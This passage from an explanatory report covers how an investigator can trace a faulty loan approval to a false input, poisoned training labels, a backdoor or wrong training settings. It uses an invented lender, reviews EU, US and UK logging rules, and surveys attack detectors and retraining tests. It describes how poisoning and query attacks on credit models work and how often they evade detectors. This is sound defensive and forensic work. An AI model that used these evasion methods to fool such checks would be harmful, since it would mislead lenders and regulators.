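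The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 disappears in rounding and the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep many more digits, but chips that do thousands of additions at once may combine the results in a different order each time.

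In the invented model, only one pair of parameters fits the data best, so every properly completed run should produce almost exactly the same model. A random forest depends more on chance, because the random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices) determines which loans each tree learns from. Retraining with another seed could move an applicant from 9.9% to 10.1% and change the decision, but a different seed would be a very weak explanation for a fall from 15% to 8%.

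### Linking a decision to a model version

A model that reproduces the score may not be the one that produced the decision. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed output and the exact model, configuration and surrounding conditions that produced it. They consider this capability missing. Without it, a regulator who tests a vendor's model usually has to assume the vendor has not changed the model since the incident.

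A lender could build a simple version with existing tools. For each decision, its system would record the time, inputs, score and action, together with the hashes of the model file and the settings. Each record would also include the hash of the one before, so altering an old record would break the chain. The lender would regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. If a customer later disputed the approval at 8%, the lender could not substitute the repaired model without being caught.

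A record of the model's hash could be false from the start if someone had tampered with the program that writes it. Even an accurate record shows only which model made the decision. The hash would still be valid if the model had been trained on poisoned data or had received a false debt figure.

A lender needs evidence from the training itself to prove which data and settings produced the model. In *SoK*, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) recommended collecting such evidence during training, because most claims about models rested on inspecting them afterwards. In a technique called proof of learning, the trainer saves the model's parameters at intervals so that a checker can repeat selected stretches of the training and compare the results. Researchers have since found ways to forge these records, so the technique is not yet dependable proof.

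The checker could repeat all of the invented model's training, but this would not reliably identify which training file was used, because relabelling 70 defaults leads to almost the same parameters as adding 875 repaid loans. Retraining can show only that a file could have produced the model. Showing that it did requires a record made at the time, such as a hash of the training file.

### Record-keeping rules in late 2026

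The EU AI Act's logging duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. The Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for credit-scoring systems to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

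| Article | Duty for a high-risk credit model | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployers, the firms that use the system, must do the same | 2 December 2027 |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | 2 August 2026 |

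The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires logging over the system's whole lifetime. Under the fuller text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a lender could arguably comply with logs that omit the model's hash or the cut-off, both of which an investigator would want.

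The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which could also be too short for a loan that takes a year to default. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires financial institutions that act as providers to keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law. The German engineering association VDE describes a similar arrangement for financial institutions that act as deployers. How long a bank must keep its logs may therefore depend more on banking rules than on the AI Act.

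Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider that has reported a serious incident must not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. Overnight retraining that overwrites the old model could easily break this rule.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and the Omnibus did not move it. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk, so the reporting duty may have little practical effect on lenders before December 2027. Even then, the Act will cover private lenders' models already in service only if their design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether routine retraining would count. Firms with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws will have to report only violations of fundamental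 rights under Article 73, as Latham & Watkins explain. A discriminatory credit model might qualify, but a single mistaken approval almost certainly would not.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their model risk guidance on 17 April 2026. The new guidance describes model inventories and adequate documentation as useful practice but does not specify which logs or files to keep. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. Regulators cannot enforce the guidance, but they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies withdrew the 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models at the same time, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

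US fair-lending rules have long required lenders to keep consumer applications and the information used to judge them, generally for 25 months. These records help an investigator check for a false input, but the rules were not written to preserve model files or training data. Regulators have begun asking banks whether they can track and audit AI agents' decisions but are not yet telling them what to do, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

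Britain has no AI statute with comparable logging duties. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, issued a statement on model risk management, SS1/23, that took effect in May 2024. The regulator expects banks to keep an inventory of their models and document how they developed them. However, the statement applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so it probably wouldn't cover a lender as small as the invented one.

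## Testing whether the fault lies in the input or in the model

With the evidence secured, the investigator can rerun the disputed application, changing one thing at a time. She can replace the logged debt figure with a verified one, and the deployed model with a reference model trained separately by the lender on trusted data with the approved settings. Testing both figures on both models takes four runs. The lender and this four-run test are invented for illustration, and there seems to be no published version of the test for credit or fraud models. Schneider and Breitinger suggest something similar when they ask whether a suspect system reacts more strongly than other models to objects connected with an incident.

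### The four runs

1. Run the logged input through the preserved deployed model. The result should match the recorded 8%. If it doesn't, she probably has the wrong model version or an incomplete log, and has to sort that out before going on.
2. Verify the inputs from records that the applicant could not have changed, such as statements obtained directly from her other lenders.
3. Write down how large a difference between scores will count as real.
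4. Run the verified input through the deployed model, then run both inputs through the reference model.

The table gives the scores for four possible histories of the 8% approval. The applicant's true debt is 2.0 in all of them.

| What happened | Deployed model, logged input | Deployed model, verified input | Reference model, logged input | Reference model, verified input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
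| Someone reported a debt of 0.82 | 8.0% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 70 poisoned labels | 8.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Backdoor, with a false broker code on the application | 7.9% | 14.9% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 44 poisoned labels and a reported debt of 1.25 | 8.1% | 10.6% | 10.1% | 15.0% |

If only the input is false, both models give the same results, 8% on the logged debt figure and 15% on the verified one. The investigator should then trace the figure back through the copies held by the lender, the credit bureau, the broker and the applicant until she finds where it changed. The model doesn't need retraining, but she should check other applications that came by the same route.

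When only the model is at fault, the logged and verified inputs are the same, so the four runs reduce to two. The deployed model gives 8.0% and the reference model 15%. A penalty of 1,000 would give 7.7%, nearly the same as the deployed model's result, so the test cannot distinguish bad data from bad settings. She should compare the deployed parameters with the approved copy, in case somebody edited them after training, and then run retraining tests. Meanwhile, the lender should review its other high-debt approvals.

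The backdoor works like the earlier broker-code example, but with nine fabricated loans instead of 20. The reference model's training data didn't include the code, so that model gives it no weight. Only the deployed model with the logged input gives about 8%, because the approval needed both the corrupted model and the false code. The next step is to restore the logged fields to their verified values one at a time, find the one that changes the score, and search the training file for records with that field's logged value. An input crafted to exploit one model's peculiarities can produce the same pattern without a backdoor.

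The test can also miss a backdoor. If the applicant really came through that broker, the code is correct and also appears in the verified input. The deployed model then gives 8% on both inputs, and the case looks like an ordinary model fault.

In the last history, two smaller faults combine. The false labels alone would have given the applicant 10.6%, and the false debt figure alone 10.1%, so the lender would have refused her either way. Together they got her approved. To measure each part, the investigator can work in log-odds, writing D and R for the two models and L and V for the logged and verified inputs:

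- effect of the input = R(L) − R(V)
- effect of the model = D(V) − R(V)
- joint effect = D(L) − D(V) − R(L) + R(V)

These add up to D(L) − R(V), the whole error, about −0.70 here. The false debt figure contributes −0.45 and the false labels −0.40. The joint effect is +0.15, because understating a debt has less effect when the model already gives debt too little weight. In the backdoor history, the joint effect accounts for almost the whole error. An investigator who finds two separate contributions has two faults to trace, and fixing only one would leave the lender exposed to the other.

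If all four runs give 15%, she has not reproduced the recorded score and has to go back to the first step. If all four give 8%, the approval may have been correct, or the reference model or the verified figure may share the fault.

The investigator only needs scores from the deployed model, not access to its internals. A bank can therefore ask its vendor to score both inputs and train a reference model on its own loans, provided the vendor still has the version that made the decision. Cai's 2020 dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Application of Machine Learning*, describes a way to check whether a remote neural network is still the original. The client finds inputs on which its own copy of the original model is least certain, because changes to the model are most likely to alter those answers, and compares the remote model's answers with the original's. For the invented lender, a debt of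 1.3 would be a useful test input. The sound model scores it at 10.4% and the lender refuses the loan, while the model with 70 false labels scores it at 6.8%.

### What can spoil the test

A reference model trained on the same bad data will agree with the deployed one. If its training data contains all 70 false labels, it also gives 8% on the verified input, and the approval looks correct. Partial contamination is harder to notice. With 30 of the false labels, the reference model would give 12%, and the investigator might attribute the four-point gap to chance. The lender's previous model is a convenient reference only if it was trained before the corruption. Otherwise, someone has to rebuild the labels from payment records. A reference model trained on another lender's customers avoids the bad data, but its results may differ simply because those customers default more or less often than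 the lender's own.

The verified figure can also be wrong or come from the wrong date. If the applicant forged the bank statement to match her form, both inputs are 0.82 and all four runs give 8%. An applicant whose debt figure was 0.82 when she applied, but who borrowed more afterwards, will appear to have lied if the investigator uses her current debt.

Differences in preprocessing, the code that prepares raw records for the model, are probably a more common problem. Equifax's 2022 error arose at this stage. Suppose the training code adds up an applicant's loans and card balances, but the live code leaves out the cards. An applicant with loans of 0.82 and card balances of 1.18 should have a debt of 2.0, but the live system gives the model 0.82. If the log holds the prepared figure, the test result looks like an altered input, even though the applicant told the truth. If the log holds only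 the raw records and the investigator prepares them with the training code, every run gives 15% and she cannot reproduce the 8%. She should run the same raw records through both versions of the code and compare the results.

### Setting a tolerance in advance

Some differences between scores are meaningless, so the investigator has to decide how large a difference must be to count before she compares them. If she sets the tolerance after seeing a gap of three points, she could too easily choose two so that the gap counts.

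The comparisons need different tolerances. Repeating the original run should reproduce the recorded score to the last digit in the log, or very nearly, so a replay that gives 7.7% where the log has 8.0% is a mismatch. The comparison using the verified input needs a wider tolerance because the input itself is uncertain. If the statements establish her debt only to within 0.1, the sound model's score could be anywhere from 14.2% to 15.8%.

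Two sound models can differ by more than that because they learned from different borrowers. With a true default rate of 15% and 1,000 high-debt loans, the standard error of the learned rate is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two models trained on separate files of this size is 1.6 points. Multiplying by 2.58 gives a tolerance of 4.1 points. Chance alone would produce a larger difference in about one in a hundred comparisons. The gap between 8% and 15% is 7 points, well outside this tolerance.

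The test is useless if the reference file is too small. With only 100 high-debt loans in the file, the same calculation gives a tolerance of 9.7 points, so a gap of seven points would fall within it. The lender needs about 210 such loans to detect a gap of that size. If the reference model uses a corrected copy of the original file instead of separate loans, most of the variation that the tolerance allows for disappears, and a smaller tolerance is reasonable.

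No simple formula gives the expected variation in scores from a random forest or a neural network, which also depend on the random seed. The investigator can train perhaps 50 reference models on resampled trusted data with different seeds and measure how much their scores for the verified input vary. She should also compare the deployed and reference models on several hundred undisputed applications. If their scores often differ by seven points on those applications, a seven-point difference in the disputed case is weak evidence of a fault.

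The closest published method is for systems that chain several neural networks together. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, alter test inputs in ways that should not matter and check whether each network's output stays within a preset limit. Over many tests, they count how often each component breaks its limit when the whole system fails. They warn against simply blaming the first component to break its limit, since an earlier one may have passed on an error too small to break its own. They applied the method to a railway inspection system.

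The same thing can happen near a lender's cut-off. An applicant whose true debt is 1.28 scores 10.3%, but reporting 1.2 lowers the score to 9.8%. The false figure changes the decision, but the error is within the 0.1 that the statements leave uncertain. Replay cannot settle one case like this, but it might settle a hundred from the same broker, because honest errors would fall on both sides of the true figures.

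### Finding the false field

With one input, it is obvious which field is wrong. Real models have dozens, and several may differ between the logged and verified records without all of them mattering. In logistic regression each field's share of the error is its weight times the difference, so the false debt figure accounts for 0.6 × 1.18, or 0.71 in log-odds. In a neural network the slope changes along the way, and one solution is to average it:

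share of field i = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × the average slope of f for field i along the straight line from x̃ to x

Here x̃ is the logged record, x the verified one and f the model's output. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) applies this method to pairs of corrupted and clean inputs, and extends it to a network's internal layers to decide what to repair. The method needs the clean record, and it doesn't work directly on decision trees, whose scores change in jumps. For trees, the investigator can swap fields one at a time and see how the score changes.

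Sometimes no independent record exists for some fields. Cai developed a method called ACAL for cases where the investigator knows that the answer was wrong and what it should have been, but not which field is false. It works in three steps:

1. Among trusted records that the model puts in the correct class, find the three most similar to the suspect record and average them.
2. For each field in turn, make a copy of the suspect record with that field replaced by the average value.
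3. Run each copy through the model. Fields whose replacement produces the correct class rank highest, in order of the model's confidence.

Suppose the invented model also counts missed payments. The suspect record has a debt of 0.82, the three most similar refused applicants have a debt of 2.0, and none of them has missed a payment. Replacing the record's debt with theirs raises the score to 15%, and the lender refuses the loan. Replacing the missed payments changes nothing, so debt ranks first.

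Cai tested ACAL on ten public datasets with five types of model, changing one field in each record to another valid value. ACAL ranked the false field first in 91.4% of cases on average and among the top three in 95.8%. Averages by model type ranged from 87.9% for decision trees to 95.2% for logistic regression. None of the datasets contained loan applications; the closest was a set of 775 company audits, where the rate was between 88% and 100%. Using only a quarter of the trusted records lowered the overall average to 89.2%.

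These figures are probably too optimistic for lending. Cai assumed exactly one false field and a sound model, and kept only test cases where the change had reversed the answer and the model was at least 65% confident in the wrong one. With a threshold of 55%, accuracy fell to 87.8%, and many disputed loans are close calls. A more basic problem is that the replacement values come from refused applicants, so replacing any influential field tends to push the record towards refusal, whether or not the original value was false. On a dataset of phishing websites, a random forest had an average rate of 77%, and six fields accounted for almost 90% of the errors. A high rank is a good reason to check a field, but it doesn't prove the value false. The replacement also doesn't reconstruct the true figure, and Cai didn't measure how close it came, only how often the method found the right field.

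Ordinary explanation tools are less useful for finding input errors. In Cai's example, a software bug dropped one permission from the record of a malicious phone app, and the classifier classified the app as harmless. SHAP, a popular method that assigns each input field a share of the prediction, ranked the false field fifth, behind four correct ones. SHAP shows how the model used the values it received, not whether they were true.

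Explanations cannot rule out a fault in the model either. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports that several explanation methods produced nearly the same pictures after the upper layers of an image-recognition network were reset to random values. Participants in the study rejected the broken model because its answers were wrong, and rarely because of the explanations.

### Accident or design

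A false debt figure may be a typing error, a simple lie or an input crafted against the model. The four-run test gives the same result for all three, so the investigator has to tell them apart by looking at how the figures are wrong.

Accidental errors are as likely to hurt the applicant as to help. Suppose a form has ten fields, two of which largely determine the score. If two fields are wrong by accident, the chance that they are those two is 1 in 45, and the chance that both errors also help the applicant is 1 in 180. Finding such a pattern is therefore good evidence that the errors were deliberate. It is still only weak evidence of an attack on the model, because anyone who lies on a loan form would think to understate their debt.

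Inputs that put a score just inside the cut-off are clearer evidence that whoever supplied them knew the model. Someone guessing would be unlikely to stop at a debt of 1.2, which scores 9.8%. One such score could be luck, but a cluster is less likely to be. If honest scores between 5% and 15% are evenly spread, only about five of a broker's 100 applications in that range should fall between 9.5% and 10%, and twenty would be hard to explain by chance. The investigator would still need to verify the figures, since the broker may have advised customers to pay off just enough debt to qualify.

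Checking whether related fields agree can help distinguish a mistake from tampering. If a clerk mistypes the loan amount, the monthly instalment no longer matches it, but an attacker can recalculate the instalment so that it does. A mismatch is therefore a sign that the record is false. If the figures are false but still match, that suggests someone altered them deliberately.

In the *FraudBench* tests, a basic check would have caught nearly all the records from the attack that ignored the loan rules, but none from the attack that followed them. Zeng and colleagues also tried capping extreme values at three standard deviations from the average, but this gave no reliable protection.

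If the investigator can verify many applications, she can compare their errors. The fixed shift that revealed altered records in the tests by Niewzwaag and colleagues would show up here too. Twenty applicants who all understate their debt by 1.18 are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. However, a fault in the lender's code can also produce identical errors. Such a fault would affect everyone whose application went through that code between two dates, including people it harmed. An attack would more likely affect applicants with something in common, such as a broker, and always in their favour.

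### Earlier queries from the same source

An attacker who doesn't know the cut-off may look for it by trial and error. Suppose a lender's website gives instant provisional decisions, and the attacker knows that it approves a debt of 0 and refuses a debt of 2. She tries 1.0 (approved), 1.5 (refused), 1.25 (refused), 1.125 (approved) and 1.1875 (approved). After these five queries, she knows that the cut-off lies between 1.1875 and 1.25, and all five are in the lender's log.

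*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for such sequences of similar queries instead of judging each query alone. One version, described in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), stores a user's last k queries and raises an alarm if their average distance from the next query is below a threshold. With k = 4, the query of 1.1875 above is on average 0.16 from the previous four, so a threshold of 0.2 would catch it.

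It would also flag a couple who try several figures to find out how much they can afford to borrow. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch for a given rate of false alarms. The trade-off is severe when honest inputs are alike. The invented lender's 1,000 high-debt borrowers all have x = 2, so the distance between any two of them is zero, and a detector that ignored who sent each query would flag them all.

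In tests on malware classifiers, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that query attacks got past earlier detectors of this kind more than 60% of the time in most cases. They got past the paper's own detector, which checks more than the similarity between queries, at most about 18% of the time. A bank would face different attackers and queries, so it could not assume that either rate would apply.

Attackers may not need to probe the model before submitting an altered input. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) compared two query attacks with five that used a substitute model. The query attacks needed between about 275 and 120,000 queries per altered record, depending on the attack and the data, while the others needed one. Submitting hundreds of loan applications would attract attention, but a payment fraudster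 or a broker with access to a quotation tool might be able to make that many queries unnoticed. The absence of earlier queries is therefore weak evidence that nobody crafted the input.

### How far to trust a detector

A detector may also check the altered record itself. Itzhakev and colleagues used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a record as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. They set it to wrongly flag fewer than 5% of genuine records. The table shows how many successful attacks it caught on three datasets, none of them financial.

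| Records | Boundary attack (many queries) | HopSkipJump attack (many queries) | Substitute model, changing important fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 100% | About 50% or less | 20% or less |
| Intensive-care patients | 95–97% | 20–30% | Under 30% |
| Video transmission quality | 25% or less | Slightly less | Close to 0% |

Attacks that needed one query were mostly the hardest to catch, but they also succeeded less often. An autoencoder, a network that flags records it cannot compress and rebuild accurately, generally did worse than the isolation forest. A detector that looked for unusual SHAP values instead of unusual records caught some attacks the other detectors missed, but on the intensive-care data it usually caught fewer than 7%.

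Itzhakev and colleagues improved detection in most settings by comparing each suspect record's SHAP values only with those of genuine records that had received the same answer. For one attack on the video data, this raised detection from 0% to 88%. A lender could likewise compare a suspicious approval with other approvals, because figures that are ordinary among all applicants may be odd among approved ones.

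*Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) proposes a check specific to models made of many decision trees, which are common in credit and fraud work. Each tree sorts every record into one final group, or leaf. The check looks for unusual combinations of leaves, and the paper reports that it outperformed several competing methods on three types of tree model.

An alarm about one application in a large batch is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose one application in 1,000 is crafted, and a detector catches a quarter of those while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 applications, it would flag two or three crafted ones and about 500 genuine ones. The investigator is in a better position because she already knows that the debt figure is false. But published false-alarm rates come from genuine records, and she needs the rate for honest mistakes. A mistyped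 record is often unusual too, so the detector may flag it almost as readily as a crafted one. The lender could measure that rate by running the detector on the original versions of records whose typing errors were later corrected.

In their 2021 survey of machine-learning governance, Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that researchers had tested only a small fraction of detectors for adversarial inputs against an attacker who adapts to them, and warned that this could prevent reliable attribution. But the 2019 paper had already tested the detection of query patterns against informed attackers, and it introduced query blinding, a general strategy for evading such detectors.

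Progress in detecting single altered records in tables is harder to find. In 2025, Dyrmishi and colleagues were still urging researchers to test attacks on defended models and to design each attack around the defence it faces. In *FraudBench* (2026), adversarial training protected the neural network better than the other defences did, but it only makes a model harder to fool, and an investigator also needs to know whether somebody tried. Itzhakev and colleagues kept related fields consistent in their attacks but did not design them to avoid the detectors they used. Tests of detectors on financial records against attackers who adapt still seem to be rare.

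An applicant who suspects that the lender looks for scores just under 10% can adapt simply by reporting a debt of 1.0 instead of 1.2, which gives a score of 8.8%. But this is a bigger lie, so a bank statement will expose it more easily.

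## Telling bad data from bad settings by retraining

If the deployed model gives the applicant 8% on her true debt and the reference model gives 15%, something went wrong in training. The cause could be false labels or a penalty that shrank the weight on debt. An investigator can usually tell which by retraining the model twice, once with corrected data and once with corrected settings. Checking the settings first takes less work.

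### Comparing the settings

The investigator lists the training program's settings next to the approved ones: the penalty, the number of steps, the learning rate, the class weights, the scaling of the inputs and the cut-off. Baggili and Behzadan would add the objective, the quantity that training minimises, because they consider a badly specified objective a major cause of AI failures. For each difference, she checks the change record to see who made the change, when, and whether anyone approved it.

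A difference may not have affected the decision. With a penalty of 100, for example, the lender would still refuse the high-debt applicant. The dates also matter, since a penalty edited on Tuesday cannot have affected a model that finished training on Monday.

Matching settings don't prove that the settings were right either. A coding error or rescaled inputs may have changed the penalty's effect, as described earlier, or someone may have restored the approved value after training.

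With logistic regression, the investigator can work out the penalty from the finished model and its training file. In a fully trained model, the pull of the data on the weight equals the pull of the penalty, so

λ = 2 × (recorded high-debt defaults − predicted high-debt defaults) / weight on debt

The model with the mistyped penalty has a weight of 0.146 and predicts 76.9 defaults among the 1,000 high-debt loans, but the file records 150. The formula therefore gives a penalty of about 1,000, regardless of the value in the configuration file. For the model with 70 false labels, the recorded and predicted defaults are both 80, so the penalty is close to zero, which matches the approved setting. The formula assumes that training ran to the end, so a run that stopped after 10 steps would appear to have a penalty of about 860.

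### Four combinations

The investigator trains the model four times, once for each combination of data (deployed or trusted) and settings (deployed or approved). The trusted data should cover the same borrowers, with labels rebuilt from payment records, so that only the labels differ from the deployed data. The table gives the high-debt applicant's score in two cases where both the data and the penalty were wrong.

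| Data | Settings | 70 false labels, penalty of 1,000 | 35 false labels, penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Approved | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Deployed | Approved | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Trusted | Deployed | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| Deployed | Deployed | 5.8% | 8.8% |

The run with the deployed data and settings should reproduce the deployed model's score. If it doesn't, the preserved file or the recorded settings are not the ones that produced the model, and the other runs can't yet reliably distinguish bad data from bad settings.

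The test is easy to interpret when there is only one fault. If the false labels are the only problem, correcting them raises the score from 8.0% to 15.0%. If only the penalty is wrong, correcting it raises the score from 7.7% to 15.0%.

With 70 false labels and a penalty of 1,000, either fault alone is enough to get the loan approved. An investigator who corrects only the labels gets 7.7%, and one who corrects only the penalty gets 8.0%. Both are below the 10% cut-off, so the loan is still approved and she might wrongly conclude that neither fault mattered. She has to retrain with both corrected to see that together they account for the approval.

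With 35 false labels and a penalty of 200, the lender would have refused the loan if either fault had been absent. Correcting the labels gives 11.1% and correcting the penalty gives 11.5%. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without a given fault. Both faults are causes by that test here, but neither is in the other case, even though the faults here are much smaller.

### Dividing the change between two causes

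In the 35-label case, the two faults together lower the score by 6.2 points. The labels' share of this drop depends on which fault comes first. The Shapley method, from game theory, averages each fault's effect over all possible orders.

| Order | Effect of the labels | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Labels first | 3.5 points (15.0% to 11.5%) | 2.7 points (11.5% to 8.8%) |
| Penalty first | 2.3 points (11.1% to 8.8%) | 3.9 points (15.0% to 11.1%) |
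| Average | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |

Each fault does less damage when the other is present, because a stronger penalty has less to shrink once the faulty labels have reduced the weight. Measured separately, the two effects add up to about 1.2 points more than the actual fall. The method splits this overlap equally between the two causes, so their shares add up to the whole change.

Chowdhury and D'Souza's method of counting failures would not divide the change this way. If the labels and the penalty were both wrong in every faulty decision, each would have a failure rate of 100%.

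The Shapley shares measure how much each fault contributed to the score, but they don't determine blame. The penalty has the larger share, but it may have been a typing error, while someone may have changed the labels to get a loan. If the person who changed the labels knew about the wrong penalty and relied on it, a court might reasonably hold them responsible for the whole result. The shares also depend on the starting point. If the approved penalty had been 50, a model trained on sound data would have scored 13.7%, and the change to 200 would have explained less.

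The method attributes exactly half of the refusal to each fault when it is applied to the decision instead of the score. Correcting the first fault leaves the refusal in place, and correcting the second turns it into an approval. Each fault is corrected second in one of the two possible orders, so they share the refusal equally. The split would be the same even if one fault lowered the score far more than the other, as long as the lender would have refused the loan with either fault alone.

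### Random variation between runs

Suppose the lender uses a neural network, and the applicant's score has a standard deviation of one point across random seeds. With one run per combination, a difference of a point or two could easily be luck. The investigator should train each combination with many seeds and compare the difference in average scores with its standard error:

standard error = s × √(2/n)

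where s is the standard deviation across seeds and n is the number of runs per combination. With 20 runs each, the standard error is 0.32 points. A gap of seven points is then far too large to be chance.

A borderline case takes many more runs. If the true averages are 10.3% with the approved settings and 9.8% with the deployed ones, the investigator needs about 54 runs of each for a 50% chance of detecting the difference at the 1% significance level, and about 120 of each for a 90% chance. She can often use fewer if she runs every combination with the same list of seeds, because some of the random variation then cancels out. This works best when the files contain the same borrowers in the same order, since the same seed may select different borrowers if someone has added or deleted rows.

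She may also find that the approved process gives this applicant different answers with different seeds. Suppose that, with trusted data and approved settings, 60% of seeds lead to a refusal and 40% to an approval. It is then hard to call the approval faulty, because a sound model could well have approved the loan.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a statistical test to decide when the majority of runs is clear. If the split between the two answers could have come from tossing a fair coin, at the 5% level, the method gives no answer. Five runs can never pass this test, because five coin tosses all agree about 6% of the time. Ten runs have to split at least 9 to 1, and twenty at least 15 to 5. If the true split is 60 to 40, it takes about 100 runs to have an even chance of a clear result.

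### Equally accurate models that disagree

Researchers call this problem predictive multiplicity, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines as competing models making conflicting predictions for the same problem. Black and colleagues, who provide some of the clearest figures for credit, trained 500 neural networks on each of several public datasets. They repeatedly drew 24 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the test cases on which at least two disagreed. They did the same for networks whose training files differed by a single record.

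| Measure | German credit data | Taiwanese credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with any disagreement, different seeds | 57.0% | 8.2% |
| Cases with any disagreement, one training record changed | 26.2% | 3.1% |
| Cases still undecided after 10 runs with different seeds | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| Cases still undecided after 20 runs with different seeds | 16.5% | 2.3% |

The networks trained on the Taiwanese data all had nearly the same accuracy (82.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points), so overall accuracy did not reveal their disagreement. The 57% is less alarming than it looks, because an applicant was counted even if only one of the 24 networks disagreed with the rest, and the German dataset is small. The undecided cases are probably a better guide to how many applicants' results depend heavily on luck.

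The effect of changing one record matters most to an investigator. If she corrects 35 false labels and the decision changes, the change may have nothing to do with those labels being false. She can check by repeatedly retraining the model with harmless changes of the same size, such as leaving out 35 undisputed loans chosen at random. If the decision changes nearly as often, the result of correcting the labels is very weak evidence that the false labels were responsible. The invented model is stable enough to avoid this problem.

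She also shouldn't use explanations to decide whether two models are alike. On the German data, Black and colleagues found that equally accurate networks shared, on average, fewer than two of the five features that most influenced a decision.

Random forests, like neural networks, can disagree when retrained. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that about 20% of predictions in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, were close to coin flips across retrained random forests. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier research found that predictions vary most near the decision boundary and that the variation disproportionately affects members of minority groups. A single retraining run is therefore least reliable for an applicant with a score near the cut-off. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) proposes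 a measure that suits such cases, the range of risk estimates that one person receives across competing models. The lender's cut-off would fall within a range of 8% to 13% but not within one of 13% to 17%.

How much retrained models disagree depends on what the investigator varies. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks for each source of randomness and found that starting weights often caused more disagreement than the order of the training data. Their datasets included spoken letters and images but no loans. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found that changing only the random seed reveals less disagreement than also changing the settings and the selection of input features. For the retraining test, the investigator should usually keep the approved settings and features fixed,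 because she wants to know what the approved process would have produced. Varying them is more relevant when a customer argues that the lender could just as well have approved a different model.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that such disagreement is inherent in training and not a failure by the provider. They read the EU AI Act's postponed duties as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific people as well as for whole datasets, and they recommend telling deployers on which cases the models disagree. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, developed a method that withholds a prediction when it would be arbitrary. A lender could send those applications to staff.

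### How settings change the effect of poisoned data

A setting can determine whether poisoned data changes a decision, even though the retraining test treats data and settings as separate causes. In the earlier backdoor example, the penalty was 1 and a high-debt applicant who used the broker code scored 5.5%. With a penalty of 10, the weight on the code shrinks from about −1.1 to −0.24, the applicant scores about 12%, and the lender refuses the loan. If someone had lowered an approved penalty from 10 to 1, the backdoor would have needed both that change and the fabricated records.

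A stronger penalty helps against poisoned data that creates a large weight, as the backdoor does, but not against the 70 false labels. Those labels make the weight on debt too small, and a stronger penalty shrinks it further, which is why the two faults together gave 5.8%.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied the effect of the penalty in detail. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks to separate pairs of images, such as aeroplanes and frogs, using 5,000 training images of which up to 35% were poisoned. The attacker knew everything about the system and tried to raise its overall error rate. For logistic regression, they compared four ways of setting the penalty:

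- With no penalty, the error rate rose sharply under attack.
- A penalty tuned on clean data before the attack gave little protection.
- A very strong fixed penalty kept the error rate steadier under attack but made the model less accurate when there was no attack.
- A penalty chosen on a small set of trusted images kept the error rate fairly low under attack and did no harm otherwise.

The benefit was larger for the neural networks, which give an attacker more freedom to move the decision boundary. Without a penalty, poisoning made the weights larger in these experiments, so a stronger penalty counteracted it. The results may not apply to an attacker who wants one type of loan approved and changes less than 1% of the labels. But they show that an approved setting that is right for clean data can still be wrong for the data the lender actually had.

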